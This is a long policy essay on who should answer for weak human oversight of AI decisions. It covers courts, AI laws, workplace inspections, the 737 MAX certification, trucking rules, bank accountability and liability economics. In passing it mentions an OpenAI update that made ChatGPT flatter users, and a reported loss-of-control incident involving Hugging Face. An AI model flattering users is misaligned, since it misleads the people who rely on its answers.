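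The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings. It also raised questions about the people who had trained and supervised the barrister and allocated work to her. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to prevent such errors, and the court said that in future cases it would ask whether they had. Few other rules on AI require similar scrutiny of the managers who set a reviewer's workload. Courts can scrutinise managers in law partly because they already supervise the legal profession, and they have no comparable power over recruiters or claims handlers.

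### Frontier models in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change the framework, they must publish the new version within 30 days and justify any material change. A company could still loosen its safeguards because a rival had done so, as OpenAI's policy allows, but it would have to publicly explain why.

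Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law's definition of such incidents includes losing control of a model, if this results in death or injury. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably didn't qualify on that ground, which is consistent with Toner's point that no existing policy required OpenAI to disclose it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

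The federal government has fewer written rules but has intervened more forcefully. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

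In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Companies now know that a model can be withdrawn after release, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. But outsiders can't see what checks would satisfy the government, or whether it applies the same standard to every company.

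### Duties and gaps in December 2026

| Duty | Holder | Proof required | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design for oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Developer of a high-risk system | People can't oversee the system effectively | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Assign able reviewers (AI Act, Article 26) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Reviewers lack competence, training, authority or support | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
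| Reduce systemic risks (AI Act) | Developer of a most advanced general-purpose model | Intentional or negligent breach | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover; withdrawal | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Restrict solely automated decisions (GDPR, Article 22) | Decision-maker, or maker of a score others rely on heavily | No real human decision, and a significant effect | Up to €20m or 4% of turnover | In force |
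| Offer safeguards for automated decisions (UK) | Decision-maker | No meaningful human involvement, and safeguards missing | Up to £17.5m or 4% of turnover | In force since February 2026 |
| Have a clinician decide medical necessity (SB 1120) | Health insurer in California | No qualified person considered the patient's case | Regulators' penalties; wilful breach can be a crime | In force since January 2025 |
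| Compensate for defective products (EU directive) | Mainly the developer | Defect, damage and causation | Compensation | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| Avoid discrimination in hiring (*Mobley*) | Employer, and perhaps the software vendor | Discrimination, and that the vendor acted as an agent | Damages | Hearing in March 2027 |
| Check AI legal research (*Ayinde*) | Lawyers and those who lead them | False material put before a court | Costs, referral or contempt | In force |
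| Publish and follow a safety framework (SB 53) | Large frontier developer | Breach of the law or of the company's own framework | Up to $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| Give early access to models (US order) | Frontier developer | None, since it is voluntary | None in the order itself | Details unpublished |

None of these laws limits how many cases a reviewer at an ordinary deployer may handle in a day, or requires a company to measure how many of its AI's errors its reviewers catch. Regulators will therefore usually learn about lax oversight from a complaint or an accident, and someone whose application an AI ranks low may never know they have a reason to complain.

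The law also leaves a gap for small financial losses. Moffatt recovered a few hundred dollars because the chatbot's written answer was available as evidence and the tribunal was cheap to use. If an AI's mistake costs 10,000 people €80 each, and each would have to prove what a reviewer did or failed to do, hardly any will sue, and the victims will bear most of the €800,000 loss themselves.

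## What happened when duties were moved between firms and regulators

Most laws on AI oversight are too new for anyone to have measured whether they make firms check more carefully. Regulators of factories, aircraft, trucks and banks have faced similar problems for much longer, and researchers or official inquiries have studied some of the results. One AI law, New York City's rule on hiring algorithms, took effect in July 2023 and now has a track record too.

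### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Employers were already responsible for safety, so the inspections added only an outside check. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the workplaces the regulator chose with 409 similar ones it did not choose.

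The random choice matters because inspectors usually go where there has just been an accident. Injuries tend to fall after a sudden rise even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute some of that fall to the inspection.

Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. In testimony to Congress (2012), Levine reported no sign that inspections drove firms out of business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The evidence on sales is much less precise, with a best estimate of a 0.2% rise but data consistent with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

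The US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn its names, so they built a comparison group by matching. They later studied a federal programme that had used a lottery and kept the records. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises that later study, which the foundation funded.

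| | California | Federal programme |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 818 | 13,251 |
| Comparison group | Matched | Random |
| Injuries counted | Compensation claims | Injuries that kept someone off work |
| Change in injuries | −9.4% | −3% |
| Statistically significant at 5% | Yes | Narrowly not (p = 0.07) |

The federal figure understates the effect of an inspection, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces and also visited some that the lottery had not chosen. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, injuries fell by an estimated 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Each inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per injury avoided, not counting what employers spent on improvements. Inspections probably help, but by less than the California result suggests.

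For AI, the most useful part of the California study may be how the researchers counted injuries. They used compensation claims, which didn't have the reporting problem of the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often find gaps in those logs and order better record-keeping, which can make a safer firm look more dangerous. After the federal regulator fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

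A regulator that relied on an insurer's own count of AI errors could make the same mistake and penalise the office that looked hardest for them. It would also have no equivalent of the compensation claim to check that count against.

### Employers who decide whether a law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023).

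A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices. They found 18 audits and 13 notices (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. A missing audit may mean that the employer has no such tool, that it considers its tool exempt, or that it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the firms that comply but not those that don't.

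The exemption resembles the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, where adding a human reviewer may exempt a decision from the rule. New York's is easier to use because nobody outside the firm routinely checks how much weight the recruiter gave the score.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women. The ratio is 0.7, below the 0.8 that US authorities commonly treat as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't forbid this result, but publishing it would give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* quotes the researchers' view that lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than complying. Nearly all published audits had ratios above 0.8, which may partly reflect which employers chose to publish. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 audit reports.

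Officials did little to correct this. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Enforcement depended on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

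The maximum fine for an employer is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If the city checks the employer and has a one in 17 chance of noticing the violation, the expected fine is roughly $32,000 a year. A single discrimination suit could cost far more.

The law did have some effect. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools, even without enforcement. This may have protected applicants from a biased tool or sent them back to a biased recruiter, but no information is collected under the law to show which happened.

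Enforcement may be changing. The city's consumer and worker protection department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a larger budget, more staff, a research division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The law firm defends companies in such investigations, so it has some reason to stress the risk of enforcement. The city has also passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It is not yet clear whether more employers will publish audits.

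### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying that new aircraft are safe. This gives the FAA access to people who know the design well, but the manufacturer still pays them.

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a new automated system called MCAS pushed their noses down. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it is a detailed account but reflects only one party's view.

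Commercial pressure is prominent in that account. Boeing wanted to compete with the A320neo, a new Airbus model (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). Managers put up countdown clocks to remind staff of deadlines. According to Roll Call's *House committee* (2020), Boeing wanted to save money by having pilots fly the plane without enhanced training, and it got the FAA's approval to remove references to MCAS from the flight manual.

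The committee also described "conflicted representation". In several instances, the FAA remained unaware of important information that could have made the plane safer, even though it had authorized Boeing employees to act for it, ASIS International reports. These employees had a duty to the regulator, but Boeing controlled their careers and needed the plane certified. A separate Senate Commerce Committee report, based on whistleblowers' accounts, found undue pressure on engineers at several manufacturers, so the problem was probably not confined to Boeing.

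Giving all the certification work back to the FAA might not have been enough. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020)), and the Senate committee's whistleblowers described understaffed certification offices. A regulator without enough experts depends on the manufacturer's knowledge even when it signs the certificate itself.

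This evidence comes from an investigation of one disaster, which limits what it can show. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone can't explain the crashes. But the case shows what can go wrong if a regulator asks an AI company's staff to test a model on its behalf. Like OpenAI's expert testers in 2025, the staff may notice a problem but have no power to stop the release. They would need protection from their employer and a way to report directly to the regulator.

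### Truckers, logged hours and speed

US truck drivers may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. They used to record their hours mainly on paper, which was easy to falsify. Since December 2017, federal law has required most of them to use an electronic device that logs their driving automatically.

In 2015 the Department of Transportation estimated that truck monitoring devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested this estimate with records of roadside inspections and crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large trucking companies already had the devices, so the researchers could compare those companies with the small ones that the law forced to adopt them.

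Drivers obeyed the limits more often. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (MH&L News) reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect, and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall, and they rose by 11.6% among the smallest operators and by 9% among companies with two to 20 trucks (Heavy Duty Trucking). Citations for speeding and other unsafe driving also increased, especially at small and medium-sized companies that had not used the devices before.

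Many truckers earn a fixed rate per mile, and the rule didn't change that. A driver who used to cover 720 miles in 12 hours at 60 miles per hour has to average about 65 to cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours. Scott similarly says in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* that the mandate reduced productivity, so drivers had to try to work faster.

The evidence on speeding is stronger than the evidence on crashes. More than 4,000 people a year die in US crashes involving large trucks, and the government had predicted a fall in deaths of well under 1%, which would be hard to detect in less than two years of data. A busier freight market could also have raised the number of crashes, though the comparison with large companies helps to allow for that. In *Compliance does not, and never will, equal safety*, written for a trucking association, Heller and Sanner reject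 the idea that the mandate's main purpose was to reduce crashes, but the government had counted on fewer crashes when it estimated the benefits.

A rule about reviewers' time could have a similar side effect. Suppose a claims handler has 360 minutes a day and must close 120 claims, which allows three minutes for each. A new law requires at least nine minutes on any claim the AI marks as doubtful, and there are 20 of those. They take 180 minutes, so the other 100 claims get 1.8 minutes each. The records would show full compliance, but the AI's confident mistakes would get less attention than before. To prevent this, the law would also have to limit the number of claims each handler must close.

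### Bankers with their names on a list

After the 2008 financial crisis, a UK parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It wrote that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced for banks in 2016 and fully extended to insurers in 2018, was meant to make senior managers individually accountable. Each has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to fulfil them. Regulators approve their appointments and can take action against those who do not take such steps.

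In principle, this places the duty better than the trucking rule did. A trucker can't change the rate per mile, but the head of operations at a bank can hire more reviewers or relax their targets.

It is much harder to say whether the regime works. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports the views of about 120 firms. Among those who answered, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The authority acknowledges that these results need caution because it regulates the firms it surveyed. In *A recent PRA report on SMCR provides feedback on the regime*, Reid points out that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the authority supervises.

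The Banking Standards Board separately asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because the employees were not describing their own conduct, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and attitudes may have been improving anyway as memories of the crisis faded.

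Enforcement records don't show whether the threat of personal liability made senior managers more careful. These managers held about 7,850 posts, and in about four and a half years firms notified the authority of 16 disciplinary cases against them. Managers may have become more careful, or firms may have been reluctant to report them. The authority opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and its evaluation, but the completed cases mostly concerned conduct that fell under older rules. Firms had cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious events between 2014 and 2018, but the authority could not tell whether the new regime had added to those cuts.

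The Financial Conduct Authority's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* covers the part of the regime in which firms certify less senior staff themselves. Most firms could not show that their assessments were effective.

The UK government has since decided to lighten the regime. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) proposed to reduce the burden on firms without undermining standards. In its response to the consultation, the government says it will cut some administrative requirements, including those for statements of responsibilities, while regulators keep their powers to intervene. One stated aim is to support growth and competitiveness, so countries as well as companies may loosen their rules because they fear losing business to rivals.

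### Inspection, visible results and penalties

The clearest measured changes in behaviour were in California and in trucking, where inspectors from outside the firm looked for something specific. In New York, employers could decide that there was nothing for inspectors to look at, and at Boeing, the company's own staff did some of the inspecting. The comparison is suggestive, but these industries differ in many other ways.

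The effect of penalties is harder to isolate. Levine suggests that inspected firms may have improved because they had to fix a violation, they learned something from the inspector or the visit made them think about safety. The trucking figures are more informative because enforcement became stricter while the rule stayed the same. Serious violations fell further, though some of that drop may have come from drivers getting used to the devices. New York also had penalties, but an employer could reasonably expect never to pay one.

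Results also have to be visible early enough to act on. Everyone notices a plane crash, but by then regulators can no longer protect the passengers. And regulators have to monitor the result they care about. When inspectors could clearly see truckers' hours, drivers adjusted their speed, which the device did not log for inspectors.

### Why AI is harder to inspect, and sometimes easier

AI changes faster than most of these regulators work. New York passed its hiring law in late 2021 and delayed it twice, and four years after passage the comptroller reported that enforcement was not working. By then, an employer might have replaced its hiring tool more than once. An annual audit can describe a version that nobody uses any more. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT flatter users reached many of them within days, whereas the federal study averaged the effect of a factory inspection over four years.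 Factories change too, but a guard fitted to a machine usually stays useful until the firm replaces the machine.

Inspectors also lack an agreed way to test AI. New York's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Two honest auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same tool.

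Regulators may not know which organizations use AI. California could inspect firms at random because it knew which ones were in dangerous industries. New York City relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State's (2026) coverage of a state audit from August. The city knows less about private employers. A regulator without a list of AI deployers can't choose them at random for inspection, so it has to rely mostly on complaints.

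In other respects AI should be easier to inspect than a factory. Software can log how long a reviewer had each file open and whether the reviewer changed the result. Relying on these logs alone would encourage the same evasion as the truckers' devices did, because a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else. But an inspector can also send known errors through the system to see whether reviewers catch them, which would be too dangerous with machine guards or aircraft.

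An inspector who planted 200 errors could estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about seven percentage points, and could repeat the test after each major update. The inspector would have to mix the errors into ordinary work over several weeks without warning, because reviewers who know an inspector is watching will probably work more slowly until the inspector leaves.

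## Arguments for holding firms, operating contexts or regulators responsible

Suppose an inspector plants errors among an insurer's claims and finds that reviewers miss half of them. People disagree about who should have to improve the checking. The insurer set the reviewers' caseload, but it may have done so to keep up with a rival, and a regulator let both companies do it.

The disagreement is partly about fairness and partly about what works. Making a company pay for the effects of a race it did not start may be somewhat unfair, but it may also be the cheapest way to get claims checked properly.

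### Making the firm pay

A firm that uses AI decides how many reviewers to hire, how many cases each must close, and when a product is ready. It usually learns of errors before outsiders do, and it keeps the money it saves by checking less.

If the firm pays for the harm, nobody outside has to work out how much checking is enough. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard argument. If a firm spends x on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident and h is the harm, society wants to minimise

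x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, the firm pays for any harm it causes. Its expected costs are then the same as society's, x + p(x)h (the cost of care plus the expected harm), so it chooses the amount of care that minimizes the total. A court needs to know only how much harm the firm caused.

Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than it should have, so the court also has to decide how much care was enough. In the worked example from the economic models, a six-minute review still lets through four errors a day, which cost outsiders €4,000. A firm that reviews this carefully pays for those errors under strict liability but not under negligence. Shavell points out that negligence therefore gives firms too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity they do, such as deciding cases with AI.

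In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that frontier AI companies should be liable because liability directly addresses the main policy problem, which is that these companies create risks for other people.

The usual objection is that rivals punish a careful firm. Whether they do depends on how much of the harm each firm pays for. Suppose two firms from the worked example compete, and one spends six minutes on each decision while the other spends one:

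| Daily cost of review and errors | Careful firm | Firm that skims |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays for 10% of the harm | €6,400 | €2,600 |
| Each pays for all of the harm | €10,000 | €17,000 |

If firms must pay for all the harm they cause, a careful firm can charge less than a careless rival. Careful checking puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage mainly when the law lets firms leave other people to bear the harm.

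However, full liability is often impossible to impose, because some victims never sue and some harms would cost more than the firm could pay. A developer may also value being first more than it fears any likely damages. The objection is serious in those cases, which resemble what the AI employees described when they wrote that no company can safely slow down alone.

Another reply is that pressure explains a firm's choice without morally excusing it. A haulage company whose drivers speed can't defend itself by saying its competitors' drivers speed too. The excuse is stronger if caution would bankrupt the firm and send its customers to a careless rival, because the customers would then be no safer.

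Others would leave responsibility with firms and add little new law. City Journal calls self-regulation the best prospect for sensible measures on AI, and cites an 1881 complaint that the railroads had outgrown the government. But the railroads did not regulate themselves for long, because Congress created a commission to oversee them in 1887.

President Trump's AI accord of autumn 2026 is an attempt at self-regulation. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is more hopeful about the accord, but only if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it.

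### Who answers inside the firm

Reviewers are the easiest to hold responsible because their names are on the decisions, but they seldom set their own caseloads and can pay very little in damages. A reviewer with €20,000 in savings risks the same amount whether a mistake costs a patient €50,000 or €2 million. Shavell lists vicarious liability as one legal response. It makes someone with control over the person at fault pay, as an employer does for an employee.

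It is still fair to hold reviewers responsible for what they control. For example, the insurer's targets are a poor excuse for a claims handler who had six minutes to review a refusal and approved it without opening the file.

A board of directors can pay for more reviewers or delay a product, but its members may know little about how the checking works. In Lichtenberg's *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), Ryan McManus, who leads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors, says that only 22% of companies in the S&P 500 and 6% of those in the broader Russell 3000 disclosed that their boards oversee AI. Some boards may do so without disclosing it. But he also says that only 29% of leaders said their boards had the right expertise to advise on introducing AI.

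A named manager, such as the head of claims, could be held responsible because they are closer to the work and usually set the targets. Britain's rules for senior bankers take this approach, though it is hard to say how much they have changed behaviour. But a firm might name a manager who has the title but not the budget, and who would then just be a more senior person to blame.

It seems best to hold responsible whoever can change what went wrong. Normally, the head of claims would then answer for caseloads, and the board for the budget and any bonus that rewards closing claims quickly.

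### Blame for the person at the controls

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why blame so often stops at the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A person operating an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, but this protects the technology at the person's expense.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank the operators used to estimate it stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe that clogged that night.

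Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew these tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

Elish argues that certification rules made it easier to blame the pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. The rules cover the software but not how well people and software work together, so under them, when a handover goes badly despite the required warning time, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

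People don't always blame the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could tell that it had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that operators are most at risk of unfair blame straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated.

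Elish's argument fits the Uber crash quite well, since Tempe's police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault. But a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators are unfairly blamed, and the operators at Three Mile Island did make serious mistakes. The argument is about how much control operators had, and it allows that they may be partly to blame. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

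### When a reviewer makes a bad system look safe

Green (2021) goes further and argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require. Green also found that the assurance that somebody is checking makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to avoid answering for the results.

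Green proposes moving the main responsibility from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Under such a procedure, the officials behind Robodebt would have had to defend income averaging in public, and someone would probably have pointed out that many people on benefits work for only part of the year.

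The experiments on AI advice partly support Green, since even experts accepted many wrong suggestions. But the Swedish breast screening trial shows that some oversight arrangements work. Green's proposal allows for this because it requires evidence about the particular arrangement.

The proposal's main weaknesses are practical. An agency under pressure to save money could commission a flattering study, and few citizens would read it. The proposal also concerns governments, and private insurers have no comparable public process, so outside pressure on them has to come from elsewhere.

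### What buyers, insurers and professions can demand

A large customer can often ask for more than a regulator can. Before buying a diagnostic tool, a hospital could demand the right to test it on its own patients, access to the tool's logs, and evidence of how many of the tool's errors radiologists catch at a normal workload. A small clinic has less bargaining power, and a job applicant screened by an AI tool has none. Customers can also create the pressure themselves if they choose whichever supplier answers fastest.

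Liability insurers have a more direct interest, since they pay when their clients cause harm. Suppose the firm from the worked example is liable for all the harm and buys full insurance. An insurer that can see how the firm reviews decisions would charge it €4,000 a day if it reviews carefully and €16,000 if it skims. Careful review costs an extra €5,000 but lowers the premium by €12,000, so the firm reviews carefully.

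This doesn't work if the insurer can't see how carefully the firm checks. The insurer then has to charge the same price whether the firm checks carefully or skims, so the firm saves money by skimming. According to Shavell, insurers in this position usually sell only partial cover, so the firm still loses something when an accident happens, though it generally takes less care than it should.

Insurers also can't make up for weak liability. If the firm had to pay for only a tenth of the harm, the difference in price would shrink to €1,200, and skimming would be cheaper again. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by an author who works for an AI underwriting company, accepts that insurers can regulate only where there is liability. It argues that they work best when victims don't have to prove fault, because insurers have sometimes helped clients argue their way out of liability.

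Some insurers have chosen not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A large company without cover bears its own losses, which might make it more careful, but a small one might go bankrupt and leave its victims unpaid. An exclusion also removes the insurer's reason to inspect how the client checks its AI or to advise on it.

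Investors can ask what proportion of errors reviewers catch, or vote against bonuses that depend only on speed. They have less reason to do either when outsiders bear most of the harm, because lax checking then raises profits.

Professional bodies can protect reviewers who disagree with their employers. A college of radiologists could set a maximum number of scans per session and support members who refuse to exceed it. The college has some power because its members are licensed, but most claims handlers and recruiters have no such body to support them.

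Professions could also help reviewers keep their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people lose the ability to check an AI system's work when they no longer do that work themselves, and recommends regular practice without the system. An employer in a hurry is unlikely to arrange such practice unprompted, because it reduces output.

### Giving each condition an owner

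When many parties shape the conditions of review, each can blame the others after a failure. The reviewer can blame the caseload, the manager can blame the budget, and the board can blame the market. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who called this the problem of many hands. Holding the operating context responsible might therefore mean that nobody is held responsible.

One reply is to divide the context into conditions and give each of them a named owner, who has to show that the condition allows proper checking. For a claims office, the list might look like this:

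| Condition | Owner | Evidence the owner must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per handler | Head of claims | Share of planted errors caught at the current caseload |
| Money for checking | Board | Cost of review compared with the cost of errors |
| What the AI's summary shows | Developer | Tests of whether handlers notice errors from the summary |
| Which claims reach a person | Head of claims | Errors in a random sample of claims that nobody reviewed |
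| Handlers' skill | Head of training | Accuracy when handlers work without the AI |
| Freedom to disagree | Head of personnel | Pay and promotion of handlers who often overrule the AI |

Responsibility lies with whoever decides how the firm responds to what customers and investors want. The list includes neither group. Wanting quick answers is not an offence, and it would be odd to punish an insurer's customers for it.

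Owners need to agree to their duties before anything goes wrong, because after an accident everyone has a reason to describe their job narrowly. Even then, some failures come from a combination of choices that are each acceptable alone. Handlers might cope with a change to either their caseload or the summary they read, but miss errors when both change in the same week. Someone also has to be responsible for how such choices interact, probably the executive the other owners report to.

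### One rule for every competitor

A rule requiring all firms to review carefully addresses the fear of losing to a careless rival. If each firm in the worked example pays for only 10% of the harm, skimming saves it €3,800 a day. The rule removes that advantage because both firms then spend €6,400. Neither has to trust the other, as long as somebody enforces the rule.

Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* makes this argument for AI, calling for enforceable safety standards that apply equally to everyone. It warns that without them, some companies will cut corners for profit while society bears the consequences. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, raises the same concern about frontier developers and wants their decisions aligned with the public interest. Antitrust law slightly strengthens the case for enforceable standards. Subscribers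 have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down, and companies have less need for such agreements when they are following a law.

Regulators have several options. Lawfare describes safety standards, with officials who monitor compliance, and licenses that companies would need before developing or deploying especially dangerous systems. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want something between self-regulation and strict approval before release, with a say for users and people affected by AI.

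However, a regulator usually knows less than the firms. It might set a rule requiring six minutes of review per decision when the AI makes 20 errors a day. If a new version makes only six errors a day, the rule wastes €1,400 a day compared with a skim, and the regulator may take years to notice. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) points out that industrialists in the steam age also argued that innovation made rules obsolete. Deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. The same argument about AI therefore deserves some suspicion, even though rules for AI will probably date faster than rules for boilers.

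A regulator can partly avoid the problem by setting a result instead of a method. It could require each firm to catch 80% of planted errors and let the firm decide how. This would also make it harder to comply only on paper, as happened when rules limited truckers' hours but not their speed. The regulator would need to choose the planted errors itself, since a firm could pass easily by planting obvious ones.

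Regulatory capture is harder to avoid. According to the World Economic Forum's article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. This matters even if nobody is corrupt, because an official who spent ten years at a developer may sincerely think its way of testing models is the only sensible one. Higher pay for public experts and delays before they can return to industry would help, but both make it harder to recruit people quickly.

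Private certifiers might supply some of the missing expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee private bodies to certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. But if developers could choose their certifier, lenient certifiers would attract more business. The government would have to catch them, which takes much of the expertise it hoped certifiers would supply.

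A national rule also can't bind foreign rivals. A Hoover Institution paper argues that governments can regulate the use of AI much more easily than its development, because AI research is public, computing power is for sale, and no country can control what everyone else builds. This is a serious objection to a rule that slows one country's developers by years, but a much weaker one to a rule about checking insurance claims in Adelaide, since insurers there must follow local law wherever their software comes from.

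### When caution is the larger cost

Some people think the greater danger is that organisations adopt AI too slowly. McManus argues that most American companies outside the frontier labs need to speed up, partly because competitors won't wait for them. He advises boards on AI for a living, so he benefits if they agree, but slow adoption can lead to deaths. The Swedish trial's figures imply that screening at a clinic that waits for more evidence misses about 67 cancers it could have found for every 1,000 women with cancer.

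McManus's own example shows that haste can also slow adoption. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems fell short of expectations, and Ford rehired veterans to train both the systems and younger staff. It later returned to the top of a well-known vehicle quality ranking. Ford might have got there sooner if it had kept the experienced engineers while testing the cameras.

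Schwartzstein and Shleifer make an economic version of this argument, in which the fear of lawsuits may discourage useful activity when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the firm. They suggest that governments could set safety standards in advance and reduce, or sometimes remove, the liability of firms that meet them. In AI diagnosis, this could persuade a cautious hospital to adopt a good tool, but it would also leave patients without compensation if the standard turned out to be too low.

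Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject both unlimited faith in AI and defending the status quo for its own sake, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They regard AI as transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly it changes society. They agree that slowing down can buy valuable time.

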